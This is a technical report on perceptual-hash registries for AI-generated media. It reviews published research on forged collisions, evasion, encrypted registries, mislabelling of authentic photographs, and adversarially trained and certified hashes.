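### Any entry or a chosen one

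Accidental collisions become more common as the registry grows. Deliberate collisions can be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted collision, the attacker doesn't care which entry the picture matches. Any match is enough to make a photograph look AI-generated, and attackers can also use untargeted collisions to overload a system with false matches. Yang and colleagues raise this second danger for filters of illegal images. In a targeted collision, the attacker picks the entry, which could tie a picture to a particular company's or user's record. Kazempourradi and colleagues give the example of an image that takes on a registered picture's credentials.

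Matching a chosen registry entry is harder than evading one. Under PDQ's recommended limit, two pictures match if their codes differ in at most 31 of 256 bits, so an evader has to change 32 bits and can use whichever ones change most easily. The codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits. To make one match the other, an attacker has to correct nearly 100 of those bits, including some that resist small changes, and leave the rest alone.

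### How often aimed collisions succeeded

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested targeted collisions on 100 images per setting. The attacker knew the full hash function and altered an unregistered product photograph to match a chosen registered one. An attempt succeeded only if the chosen entry became the top match among the registry's nearly 99,000 pictures and passed the threshold for one false match in a million pairs. The researchers ran the real hash on the finished image, as they had in their evasion tests.

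The copy detectors did worst. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, 87 percent of the images became their target's top match under the ISC21 winner, and 60 percent did under SSCD. At 8 steps, the rates rose to 100 and 97 percent, compared with 36 percent for DINOv2-S and 5 percent for the image network OpenCLIP.

The hand-designed hashes resisted the attack much better. Even with a limit of 16 steps, it succeeded for only 6 percent of images against PDQ and 4 percent against the ISCC Image-Code. The average image quality Kazempourradi and colleagues report at this limit corresponds to a typical change of about 9 steps per value. That is close to the mildest setting in the evasion tests by Sun and colleagues, where viewers would notice the damage.

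With 100 images, a 6 percent success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent, so the test can't rank PDQ against the ISCC code. Still, 6 percent is not negligible. At this threshold, an unrelated picture would match a chosen entry by chance about once in a million attempts, so the attack succeeded about 60,000 times as often as chance.

The threshold was looser than the limit of one in ten million that Kazempourradi and colleagues used for their main detection results. The same altered images would have collided no more often at the stricter limit, because any collision that passes it also passes the looser one. Tightening the threshold as a registry grows therefore makes collisions harder, but it also makes evasion easier. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harder collisions would become at the limits a registry of ten million entries needs.

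A more capable attacker could do better than these figures suggest, because Kazempourradi and colleagues used simple attacks. PDQ's low rate is evidence that faint collisions are difficult to produce, but PDQ isn't immune to collisions. Yang and colleagues point to earlier research that produced them for PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

### Whether tolerance of edits makes a hash easier to steer

Kazempourradi and colleagues observe that the descriptors most robust to ordinary edits are also the easiest to forge. They explain that a copy detector's similarity score changes smoothly as the pixels change, so a cropped or recoloured copy still scores close to its original. An attacker who knows the network can use this smoothness to find which alterations bring a picture closer to its target. A PDQ bit, by contrast, stays the same until its coefficient crosses the median, which gives the attacker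 less information about which alterations help.

The results for the six methods let a reader check this explanation.

| Method | Right entry first after ordinary edits | Detected at the strict limit | Collisions with a chosen entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 91.9% | 75.5% | 87% at 4 steps, 100% at 8 |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% | 60% at 4 steps, 97% at 8 |
| DINOv2-S | 87.7% | 61.2% | 36% at 8 steps |
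| OpenCLIP | 86.4% | 35.6% | 5% at 8 steps |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% | 6% at 16 steps |
| ISCC Image-Code | 55.8% | 42.7% | 4% at 16 steps |

The two copy detectors tolerate edits best and are the easiest to forge, while the two hand-designed hashes tolerate edits worst and are the hardest to forge. The systems in between follow this pattern less closely. DINOv2-S ranked the right entry first only about 5 percentage points less often than SSCD, yet the attack succeeded against it about a third as often. OpenCLIP ranked the right entry first nearly as often as DINOv2-S and was far harder to forge. Vector length doesn't explain the difference between SSCD and OpenCLIP either, since both use 512 numbers.

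Among the four learned networks, the collision rates follow the detection rates at the strict limit much more closely. The thresholds may explain this. SSCD's training spreads unrelated pictures apart, so its threshold can leave a wide zone around each entry without causing many false matches. That zone takes in altered copies, but it also gives an attacker a larger target. OpenCLIP mostly describes what a picture shows, so unrelated pictures of similar things presumably score close together. Its threshold then has to be strict, so it rejects most genuine altered copies along with most forgeries.

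This can't be the full explanation, because PDQ detected more copies than OpenCLIP, yet the attack succeeded about as rarely against PDQ as against OpenCLIP, even when it was allowed twice as much change. Four learned networks are also too few to separate the possible causes, especially since the two easiest to forge were trained on the same dataset.

The evasion results are a further problem for the smoothness explanation. The white-box attacker evaded every learned descriptor on all 100 images with changes of at most 2 steps. Although stable under ordinary edits, these networks are very unstable under changes chosen to exploit them. If a faint change could move a descriptor only slightly, the descriptor would resist both evasion and collisions, because an unrelated picture would stay far from its target. "Smooth" can therefore only mean that an attacker can easily find a useful direction,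 and we can infer little from that about how far the descriptor moves.

ISCC was easy to evade because disturbing its border-trimming step changes the resulting code. The change doesn't move the code towards any particular registry entry, though, as a deliberate collision requires.

Resistance to evasion and resistance to collisions conflict most clearly when researchers train a hash to withstand attacks. Yang and colleagues describe the goals as competing, because a hash has to give consistent codes for versions of one picture and distinct codes for different pictures. When Singhi and colleagues trained DinoHash, their initial objective rewarded the network only for giving an attacked image the same code as the original. The network met this objective perfectly by giving every image the same code, which makes evasion impossible but makes every pair of images collide. The researchers fixed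 this by training the network to stay close to the codes it had produced before it was trained against attacks.

An operator judging a hardened hash needs both its evasion rate and its deliberate-collision rate, measured on the same version of the hash, at the same threshold and with the same limit on visible change.

### What encryption hides from an attacker

Singhi and colleagues claim that encrypting the stored hashes makes collisions impossible. That would follow if the database were the only source of a registered picture's hash.

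| | In the benchmark's collision tests | In the encrypted registry |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | The attacker knows it in full | Whoever searches must run it before encrypting the result |
| Registered picture | The attacker aims at a chosen one | Public once its user posts it |
| Stored hashes | Unnecessary, as the function computes the same hash from the picture | Hidden |
| Search results | Used to judge success | One yes or no per search |

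Encryption hides the only item on this list that the attacker in the published tests did not need. In the prototype, the user's device encrypts the hash before sending it, so the device must already have the hash function. Singhi and colleagues have also released DinoHash publicly.

The argument would be stronger for a database of illegal images, since few people have those images. Yang and colleagues had to assume that their attacker had both the images and their hashes. In a registry of AI-generated media, the pictures people most want to trace are already in circulation, so an attacker could get them more easily.

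Encryption protects entries whose pictures nobody has published, and it denies an attacker who steals the database a long list of hashes to choose a target from. It also limits inversion, which is reason enough to consider it. But it doesn't stop an attacker from using a widely shared picture as a target.

Because the registry's yes-or-no answer doesn't identify the matching entry, an untargeted collision looks the same as a targeted one, and a forged match is harder to recognise. Decrypting the image copies that Singhi and colleagues suggest storing would expose a collision, because the two pictures would plainly differ.

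### What the attack-resistant training shows

Singhi and colleagues also rely on training, which they say makes both evasion and collisions extremely difficult, even for someone with DinoHash's full weights. If they are right, the training would matter more than the encryption, because it would also protect public pictures.

The test measured evasion by altering images to change their codes as much as possible. DinoHash scored 62.0 percent at 4 steps and 64.8 percent at 8, while NeuralHash scored 0.1 percent and zero. The table labels the score only "performance". If it is the share of bits left unchanged, the attack changed roughly 35 of DinoHash's 96 bits. That would be a large improvement on NeuralHash, but 35 changed bits would still be more than enough to evade a threshold of 22.

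The higher score at 8 steps is also suspicious. An attacker allowed 8 steps can make every change available to one limited to 4, so a well-run attack should do at least as much damage. This suggests that the attack missed the worst changes at 8 steps. Sun and colleagues later evaded DinoHash on every image they tried, although they allowed more visible changes.

The encrypted prototype's example threshold of 8 bits would protect better against collisions than against evasion. Unrelated DinoHash codes differ in about 48 bits, so an attacker would have to flip about 40 of those bits to match a chosen entry, while an evader would need to change only about 8. Singhi and colleagues didn't try to make one image's code match another's, so whether a faint change to an image could cause such a collision is an open question.

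### Collision tests still missing

Kazempourradi and colleagues describe collision results for six image methods, but not for DinoHash or the keyed DINOv2 code. An operator can't infer the missing results from the evasion results, because DINOv2-S and SSCD were equally easy to evade, yet the attack forged matches for 36 percent of images against one and 97 percent against the other.

The same gap affects hashes with added protection. Sun and colleagues state that they studied evasion rather than targeted collisions. Their defence changes each picture before publication so that slightly altered copies match it by a wider margin, and an optimisation term keeps unrelated pictures from matching as well. They checked for false matches only with unaltered, unrelated pictures, not with pictures deliberately altered to match a registry entry. The wider margin could make such deliberate matches easier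 to produce.

Yang and colleagues come closest to a general answer, because they trained a hash called CertPHash against both evasion and collision attacks and then calculated guarantees for it. They report a certified no-collision rate of 95 percent for changes of up to 8 steps. The rate was zero for a comparison hash trained on simulated attacks instead of with their guarantee-based method. The zero means that the calculation could not rule out any attack, not that every attack would succeed. DinoHash's training also used simulated attacks, so it has no guarantee either.

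The 95 percent figure covers pairs of images from a test set, at sizes up to 64 by 64 pixels. Yang and colleagues limited the check this way because the set of possible images is infinite. Someone trying to create a false match in a registry could start from any photograph, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a registered picture is safe.

The benchmark tested only attackers who knew each hash function in full, so it doesn't measure collision rates for attackers without that knowledge. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier black-box attacks that forged collisions for older hashes, while Madden and colleagues tested only evasion and inversion. An operator who keeps the hash function private therefore has little evidence of how much secrecy reduces collisions. For audio and video, Kazempourradi and colleagues report attacks that prevent matches but none that create false ones.

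Their image tests also differ from the case that matters for a registry of AI outputs, because both the altered pictures and their targets were product photographs from the same catalogue, often on white backgrounds. A news photograph may differ more from an AI-generated picture than two product photographs differ from each other, which could make it harder to force a collision with only faint changes. As in the evasion tests, the researchers didn't recompress the altered images before scoring them, so the results don't show how many forged matches would survive an upload.

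An operator can test how well a candidate hash resists deliberate collisions by altering a varied set of genuine photographs so that their hashes match those of pictures from the operator's own generator. The operator would count a success only when the real registry reports the match at its working threshold, and would score each image again after ordinary recompression. At least 100 photographs per setting would allow a comparison with the published rates.

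## Keeping authentic media from being labelled synthetic

A registry can report a genuine photograph as AI-generated even when its hash function works perfectly. A better hash or a stricter threshold can reduce chance matches and deliberate collisions, which happen because two different pictures have similar codes. Neither helps if the registry holds the photograph itself by mistake or a copy that someone edited with AI, or if the match is correct but the platform's label exaggerates what the AI did.

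| Route | What goes wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance match | An unrelated photograph's hash falls within the threshold | A threshold tested at the registry's full size, and a look at the registered picture before labelling |
| Deliberate collision | Someone alters a photograph until it matches an entry | A hash that resists forging, and the same look at the registered picture |
| Wrong entry | The registry holds a picture that no AI system made | Limits on who can add entries, and quick withdrawal of bad ones |
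| AI-edited copy | The registry holds an edited version, and the untouched original matches it | A record of whether the system generated the picture or edited an upload |
| Uninformative label | A platform presents a small AI edit as if the whole picture were synthetic | A display of the original and the edited area |

Comparing a picture with the registered one usually exposes a deliberate collision. For the last three routes, though, this can make matters worse, because the two pictures are the same or nearly so and looking at both seems to confirm the match.

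### How one wrong entry spread

Meta keeps hashes of images that break its rules in databases called Media Matching Service banks, and its software can remove any post that matches one. In January 2022 it removed a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia had posted 16 months earlier. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that the cartoon broke no rule and that a human reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank for criminal organisations.

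The matching correctly linked copies of the cartoon to a stored copy of the same cartoon, so no choice of threshold would have prevented the removals.

The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. But 210 of the 215 appeals that users filed against removals of the cartoon succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the entry in the bank. Meta deleted the entry only after the Board took up the case, about a month after removing this user's post.

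The appeal figures undercount the mistakes, because every removal was wrong, including those that nobody appealed. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing that number, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems.

Meta already required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, and an automatic alert flagged entries whose removals users often overturned. The alert went off around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. The Oversight Board could not establish whether the engineers who received the alert had told the people responsible for checking the entry.

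The Board asked Meta to re-review entries that lose many appeals, to limit how long correction takes, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first two requests in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, but refused the third, saying that figures for individual banks could confuse people without more context.

Meta expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses matched content after a few successful appeals so someone can review it. Staff also move harmless images into "ignore" banks, which stop the software from acting on them again. In February, Meta (2023) reported that some teams had begun small-scale tests and that work on both accepted requests was still in progress.

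A circuit breaker that paused any entry after five straight successful appeals would probably have stopped the cartoon's removals long before the 210th successful appeal, and it would rarely interrupt a correct entry. If, for example, reviewers wrongly grant one appeal in ten when an entry is correct, and their decisions are independent, the first five appeals against a correct entry all succeed with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. At the cartoon's success rate, the probability is about 0.89. The one in 100,000 figure is optimistic because reviewers who see the same picture may make the same mistake, but a mistaken pause requires only one extra review.

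### Correcting a registry of AI outputs

Software normally writes the entries in a registry of AI outputs, so errors are less likely to come from a reviewer's mistake. But a software fault that logged users' uploads instead of the finished outputs could register thousands of real photographs. A dishonest participant could also register pictures its system never made. The blockchain design by Mohit and colleagues would preserve false entries as well as correct ones, so an operator using such a ledger needs a separate list of withdrawn entries and has to check it during every search.

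A registry operator can easily check a suspicious match by comparing dates. A photograph that a newspaper published before the matching entry was registered can't be a copy of the registered output, provided the registry's timestamp is accurate. The operator should rely on the publication record or a signed date, because anyone can change the date in unsigned metadata.

When a registry withdraws an entry, platforms should also reverse the decisions they based on it. In the Colombian case, Meta restored the other copies of the cartoon and cancelled the resulting penalties on users' accounts. A registry serving many platforms can prompt the same corrections only if its operator logs which platforms received a match for each entry.

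An "ignore" list is riskier when used to exempt authentic media from AI labels than when used to exempt a cartoon that breaks no rule. A list of perceptual hashes that protects a news photograph also protects lightly doctored versions of it, while a list of cryptographic hashes doesn't protect recompressed copies. An operator could instead use the list to send matches to a moderator, who would compare the upload with the photograph on file.

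### When the registry holds an edited copy

Suppose a photographer asks an AI editor to remove a power line from a photo of a flooded street, and the service registers the result. A newspaper then publishes the untouched original. When a platform looks up the original, the registry will probably return the entry for the edited copy, and the platform may label a genuine news photograph as AI-generated.

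The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues gives an idea of how likely this is. It used edited copies to search for registered originals, whereas here the original is the query and the edited copy is in the registry. But Hamming distance and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, so the scores should carry over.

As described earlier, SSCD nearly always accepted a match after a small edit but rejected most after a large one. A genuine photograph is therefore most at risk of being falsely labelled synthetic when its AI-edited version differs from it the least.

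The risk may differ for an AI editing service. The test used product photographs, and only one of its six kinds of edit used a neural network to fill in part of the picture. Some AI editors redraw the whole frame even when the user asks for a small change, which could change the hash more.

A stricter threshold can't solve the problem, because a registry has to tolerate small changes. Compressing a synthetic picture and removing a power line from a real one may each change a few bits of the hash, so you can't tell from the distance between hashes which of the two happened.

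Ordinary false-match tests use photographs unrelated to any registry entry, so they don't detect when a genuine photograph matches a registered edit of itself. An operator can measure this error by running genuine photographs through its own editing tool, registering the outputs, and searching with the originals. The number of photographs at risk depends on how much people use the tool. If a service registers ten million outputs a month and a tenth are light edits of uploaded photographs, up to a million genuine photographs a month could start to match, even if the false-match rate for unrelated photographs is very low.

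AI-altered versions of real photographs already enter matching databases. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures OSB 1* (2024) describes an Instagram post containing a real photograph of a woman and an AI image of her that appeared to be based on it. Meta removed the post and added the AI image to a Media Matching Service bank. Whether such an entry would also match the real photograph depends on how much of the picture the AI changed.

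### What to record about an edit

The simplest safeguard is to record whether the system generated each picture from a prompt or edited an upload. A match with an edited entry then supports only a limited claim, such as "an AI-edited version of this picture exists", because the copy being checked may be that version or the original.

An operator can also store the hash of the upload and check which of the two versions a query resembles more. This works for large edits, but after a small one the two hashes may be identical. Even if they differ by a bit or two, compressing the query could move its hash closer to the wrong version.

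Software then has to compare the pictures themselves, and AI edits are among the hardest to find. In a test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, software that marked the edited areas had an F1 score of 0.93 for replaced text and 0.84 for recolouring, but only 0.56 for areas that a neural network had filled in, because a good fill of a plain background changes few pixels.

Dividing the picture into tiles and comparing their PDQ codes did not work. It scored 0.04 because recompression alone changed the codes.

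The editing software already has the outline of the area it changed, so the service can store that outline with the registry entry instead of inferring it later. The outline takes little space and reveals less than a stored copy of the user's upload. It shows which part of the registered version to check, but someone still needs a picture of that version to tell whether the suspect copy contains the edit.

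Another option is to leave light edits out of the registry. A match would then always point to a picture that the system had generated or heavily altered. But the operator would need a rule for what counts as light, and the size of the edited area is a poor guide. Replacing a face in a crowd may alter less than 1 percent of the picture and still change what it appears to prove.

### Microsoft's reversal scenarios

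Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Their main example of making authentic content appear synthetic is a thought experiment. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool adds a watermark and a signed manifest, which accurately records that AI modified part of the image. The attacker then relies on a platform to present the picture in a way that makes it appear synthetic.

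A platform that reads only the watermark might label the picture as AI-generated or AI-modified without further detail, so viewers could not tell that nearly all of it came from a camera. The false impression comes entirely from the label. The watermark is real and the signed record is true, so no security mechanism has failed.

A better display would also read the manifest, show a thumbnail of the original photograph, and mark the area that the AI changed, so viewers could see that the edit was trivial. Young and colleagues recommend the thumbnail and the marking, and want platforms to let users download the full manifest so that fact-checkers can examine it. They also note that some photo applications apply AI touch-ups automatically, so a photographer may not know that the photo was edited.

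Meta had a similar display problem in 2024, though no attacker was involved. Instagram and Facebook labelled some real photographs "Made with AI" because retouching software had written an AI marker into their metadata. After photographers complained, Meta changed the label to "AI info". The new wording was less misleading, but viewers still couldn't tell from it what the AI had done.

A registry can make this problem worse. In the Microsoft scenario, only the edited file carries the watermark, so copies of the unedited photograph are not labelled. If the AI tool also registers its output, those copies may match the registry entry too. A platform that shows which area was edited must then also make clear that the copy on screen may not contain the edit.

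A registry that stores hashes rather than images can't supply the thumbnail that Young and colleagues recommend, but it could still return the type of operation, the date and the outline of the edit if the operator recorded them. Without any of these, the platform has no basis for claiming that AI generated the picture, and a careful label would note only that the picture is similar to an entry in a particular company's registry.

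Two further scenarios involve false claims about a picture's source or date. In one, an attacker strips the marks from an AI-generated image and adds a signed claim that a camera took it. In the other, an attacker changes the unsigned date on a real photograph so that a current event looks like an old one. The photograph is still genuine, but viewers may dismiss it as evidence of current events. Young and colleagues would protect against this by showing the public only secured provenance information and ignoring dates anyone can edit.

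### The liar's dividend

A wrong label does the most harm when the photograph is evidence against someone. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Such denials become more plausible as people learn more about convincing fakes.

Five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults tested whether the tactic works for politicians. Participants read about real scandals involving four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, and in two of the experiments some watched video instead. The main comparison was between participants who saw no response from the politician and participants who saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it had become to know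 what was true, and the other blamed political opponents.

After written reports, the two versions of the false denial raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response to a written report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. Denials gained more support than apologies but did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some participants may have backed the politician without being convinced that the story was false.

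Denials worked much less well against video. Three of four tests found no significant gain, but the statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in an experiment run just after the 2022 midterm elections. A further experiment found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

These experiments measured what politicians gain from an unsupported denial, and none showed participants a registry match, a watermark result or a provenance label. A mistaken label from a platform would give a liar what looks like independent confirmation, and might help most with video, where denials alone mostly failed. The fact-checking result makes this more plausible because it suggests that people respond to outside checks. But researchers can't infer the size of the effect from these experiments. To measure it, they would have to show people genuine footage with a false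 AI label, both with and without a denial from the person shown.

Young and colleagues report a trend of people using the results of AI detection tools to dismiss authentic content, and cite an article about protests in Iran. Such cases need a different remedy from a faulty registry entry, because a classifier produces a new estimate each time someone submits a picture, leaving no single entry to withdraw. Different tools may also disagree about the same photograph. Misleading metadata, as in Meta's 2024 labels, calls for better wording and more detail. A registry error is easier to trace, because someone can identify the entry and correct every decision that depended on it.

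Genuine pictures may also lose credibility because they carry no label. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may grow more sceptical of media without provenance records as such records become common. That would hurt people who film abuses on ordinary phones and have no access to signing tools. A registry can't be used to authenticate their footage, because finding no match is only weak evidence that media is genuine.

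Correcting a false label promptly is especially important when the picture documents wrongdoing. If a platform quietly deletes the label, the accused person can keep circulating a screenshot of it. The platform should publish the correction where the label appeared, explain which registry entry or rule caused the mistake, and notify the person who posted the picture.

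## Hardening the hash and reading its guarantees

Correcting a wrong match quickly limits the harm it does. A hash that resists manipulation would prevent some wrong matches and make evasion harder. Developers have tried to train hashing networks to have this resistance and, more recently, to add protection around existing hashes.

Papers on hardened hashes support their claims with two kinds of evidence. An attack test shows that certain attacks failed on certain images. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack can alter the result by changing the image within a stated limit. The size of that limit matters as much as the proof, and in published certificates for perceptual hashes it ranges from 8 steps out of 255 on every colour value to an average of less than a tenth of a step.

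### Training on attacked images

Andriushchenko, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ARIA*, were early to apply adversarial training to provenance matching. The software first makes two altered versions of every picture in a batch, for example by rotating or compressing it. It then searches for the faint change to each version that most disrupts the network's ability to tell which versions belong together. Finally, it adjusts the network to pair them correctly despite that change. In symbols, the training solves

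min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a batch of altered pictures, and δ is the attacker's change, which can shift each colour value by at most ε. The penalty L grows when versions of the same picture get dissimilar vectors or different pictures get similar ones, and E denotes its average over batches.

In the main test, the researchers used manually edited pictures to search a collection of the originals and two million stock images. The attacker knew the whole network and could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The table shows how often the right original ranked first.

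| Network | Edited pictures | Edited pictures after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier provenance network | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| New training pictures, no attack training | 88.6% | 0.4% |
| New training pictures and attack training | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| The same, with a binary code | 87.5% | 76.4% |

Better training pictures account for most of the gain on unattacked images, and attack training accounts for nearly all the resistance to attacks. The researchers saved every attacked image as a JPEG before scoring it, a step missing from the October 2026 benchmark, so the results apply to files that someone could post.

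Attack training roughly doubled training time but didn't slow lookups. It reduced accuracy on pictures with ordinary alterations, such as compression, from 97.8 to 96.4 percent.

The resistance weakens outside the range used in training. In a test with only 500 other images in the database, the hardened network found the right original for 50.6 percent of pictures changed by up to 16 steps, and 9.8 percent at 32 steps. The 85.1 percent figure measures only the ranking, so some of those copies might still miss a registry's threshold.

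Andriushchenko and colleagues also hardened a network for the opposite goal of matching compressed copies of a picture but not edited ones. Such a network could help a registry avoid confusing a photograph with its AI-edited version. Under attack, the share of edited pictures that it told apart from their originals rose from 23 to 66 percent, but the share of unedited copies that it recognised fell from 66 to 38 percent, a loss few registries could accept.

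They found that an attacker could also mislead image comparison software. One such program sorts pairs of pictures into unchanged, edited and unrelated, and highlights the edited area. Its average precision fell from 96.4 to 0.6 percent under attack, and attackers could make it highlight an area of their choice. After adversarial training, its average precision was 95.5 percent without an attack and 90.7 percent with one. An operator who shows moderators an automatic comparison should therefore harden the comparison software as well as the hash.

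Hardening may also weaken privacy. When the researchers searched for images with the same code as a given picture, the ordinary network produced meaningless fine texture, while the hardened one produced images with roughly the right shapes. They present this as an advantage because it means the code reflects what people see. But it also means that anyone who obtained a stored code and the network could learn more about the picture.

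### What DinoHash's training adds

DinoHash's training differs from ARIA's in its target output. Singhi and colleagues froze a copy of the original hash and trained a second copy to give each attacked picture the code that the frozen copy gives the clean picture. They also penalized changes to the codes of unattacked pictures, with 500 times the weight of the first penalty. Training ran for 20,000 batches of 256 images, with changes of up to 8 steps.

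Training against the frozen copy prevents the collapse described earlier, but it also makes the hardened hash imitate the original. The training therefore does not optimize the hash to separate unrelated pictures better or to tolerate more cropping.

Singhi and colleagues argue that hashes are naturally harder to attack than classifiers because an attacker has to change at least half of the bits instead of one output. But at DinoHash's threshold of 22, changing 23 of the 96 bits is enough to avoid a match.

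Sun and colleagues evaded DinoHash on every image, but even their mildest attack made larger changes than its training covered. That training covered changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, which in a 512-by-512 picture add up to at most about 28 on their scale, while their mildest attack averaged 39. Their result therefore doesn't show how well DinoHash resists changes within its training range. The best evidence on that is its developers' own test, but the odd results suggest that the attack used in that test missed the worst cases.

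Singhi and colleagues had seen how unreliable such tests can be. They first tried DISCO, a published defence reported to be robust, but a standard attack easily defeated it.

### Training a hash that a computer can check

Certified training avoids this problem by calculating how far any permitted change could move the output. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that multiplies a number by 2, then 3, then 4, and replaces negative results with zero between the steps. If an attacker can set the input anywhere from −1 to 2, the first result lies between −2 and 4. Replacing negatives with zero leaves 0 to 4, and the next two steps give 0 to 12 and 0 to 48, so no attack within that input range can push the output outside 0 to 48.

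In a large network, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer and can become too wide to prove anything. CertPHash is therefore trained to keep them narrow. One penalty measures how far an attacked picture's code could move from its target, which comes from an existing hash such as PhotoDNA or PDQ. Another applies when the codes of two different pictures could come within the match threshold of each other. A third stabilises the ranges early in training and then fades out.

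CertPHash's evasion results are strong. For all 10,000 photographs tested, the checking software proved that changing a picture by up to 8 steps could not break its match with the original. It could prove this for only 0.01 percent of photographs with a comparison network trained on simulated attacks. Attacks that changed pictures by about 9 steps evaded the comparison network for 68.8 percent of photographs and CertPHash for 1.0 percent.

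These photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels, but the proof can also apply to larger uploads if the software shrinks them by averaging neighbouring pixels. No value in the small version can then change by more than the largest change in the full-size picture. The proof doesn't cover cropping or rotation, which move the content instead of adding a small change to each value.

The proof against collisions covers much less. Yang and colleagues could run it only on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with a four-layer network, because the calculation was too demanding for anything larger. For each digit, the software estimated which images within 96 steps of it at every pixel could produce a matching code. It found no overlap with another digit's set for 95.4 percent of the digits. An unrelated photograph usually differs from a registered picture by more than 96 steps at some pixel, so a forger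 would normally start outside the range the software checked.

An attack test gives more relevant evidence. The researchers tried to alter 6,000 face photographs so that each one's hash matched the nearest of 6,000 hashes of explicit images. The most strongly hardened network produced no collisions at 8 attack steps, which puts the attack's true success rate below about 0.06 percent. Its collision rate was 0.04 percent at 16 steps and 21.3 percent at 32.

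### What the certified hash costs in accuracy

A loose match threshold makes resistance to evasion easier to prove. For the PDQ version, Yang and colleagues counted two codes as a match if they differed in at most 90 bits, while PDQ's recommended limit is 31. Even random 256-bit codes fall within 90 bits of each other about once in 850,000 pairs. At that rate, each search of a registry with ten million entries would return about 12 false matches.

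In tests of ordinary accuracy across 16 kinds of alteration, CertPHash had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for PhotoDNA. ROC-AUC is 1 when every true pair scores above every false pair and 0.5 for guessing. These averages don't establish that hardening leaves accuracy intact, because ROC-AUC mostly reflects how well a system separates typical pairs. It is a poor measure of very rare false matches, such as one in ten million unrelated pairs.

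Sun and colleagues found far more false matches when they tested two versions of CertPHash on pairs of unrelated photographs at their own threshold. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9 percent of the pairs. At that rate, a search of a million entries would return 59,000 false matches. The PDQ version matched every pair. Yang and colleagues describe training that version only on handwritten digits, which may explain its failure.

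Training CertPHash on photographs took almost six hours on one graphics processor, compared with a little over one hour for an unprotected network of the same size. Once trained, both networks take the same amount of computation to hash a picture. The obstacle for a registry is the false-match rate, which an operator would have to measure again after retraining the network on larger and more varied pictures.

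### Protecting a hash without retraining it

DualShield, the defence by Sun and colleagues, does not change the hash function. Its first part is the pre-publication adjustment described earlier, which helps altered copies match by a wider margin. The adjustment changes no colour value by more than 16 steps, and the owner publishes and registers the adjusted version.

The second part works at lookup, when the software adds random noise to both the registered picture and the upload, hashes them, and checks whether they match. It repeats this 100 times with fresh noise and takes the majority decision. It runs another 5,000 noisy comparisons to measure how secure that decision is. If an attacker has moved a copy just past the threshold, most noisy versions of it may still match.

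The certificate comes from the 5,000 comparisons and has a short formula:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

- R is the certified radius. The proof covers every change to the upload whose total size is below R, where total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, 0.10 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
- p is a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy comparison reports a match. The calculation sets it so low that the true probability is below it for at most one pair in a thousand.
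- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of normally distributed values below a given number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If all 5,000 comparisons match, the cautious estimate of p is 0.001^(1/5000) ≈ 0.9986. Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 2.993, so R ≈ 0.10 × 2.993 ≈ 0.299. If only 4,500 match, the estimate of p is about 0.886 and R falls to about 0.12.

The proof works because a change to the upload only shifts the centre of its noise. After a change of total size d, the probability of a match is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the first example, a change of 0.2 leaves that probability at 84 percent or more. As long as d is smaller than R, the probability stays above one half, so a match remains the majority result.

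### How small a certified change is

Sun and colleagues report an average radius of about 0.299 for all eight hashes, the highest value 5,000 comparisons allow, so the figure mainly reflects how many comparisons they ran. Ten times as many would raise the maximum only to about 0.36. The PDQ version of CertPHash also reached the 0.299 maximum, since a hash that matches everything always gets a perfect score. A certified radius is therefore meaningful only alongside a false-match rate.

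Converting the radius into pixel changes requires the right scale. The paper's tables give it in "normalized-input coordinates", but the method keeps the images, the noise and the clipping on a scale from 0 to 1. A 512-by-512 picture has 786,432 colour values. Spread evenly over all of them, the certified change is

0.299 / √786,432 ≈ 0.00034, or about 0.09 steps out of 255

An ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than one step. The same total would let an attacker change about 5,800 of the values, or 0.7 percent, by one step each. Resaving a picture as a JPEG normally changes far more.

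| | Total change | Typical change per colour value | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.299 | 0.09 steps | 1 |
| Smallest attack tested | 39.3 | 11 steps | 131 |
| Middle attack | 89.7 | 26 steps | 300 |
| Largest attack | 179.2 | 52 steps | 599 |

The certificate also does not cover the invisible changes, typically about one step, that broke every learned descriptor in the October benchmark. How well DualShield withstands real attackers therefore has to be judged from attack tests.

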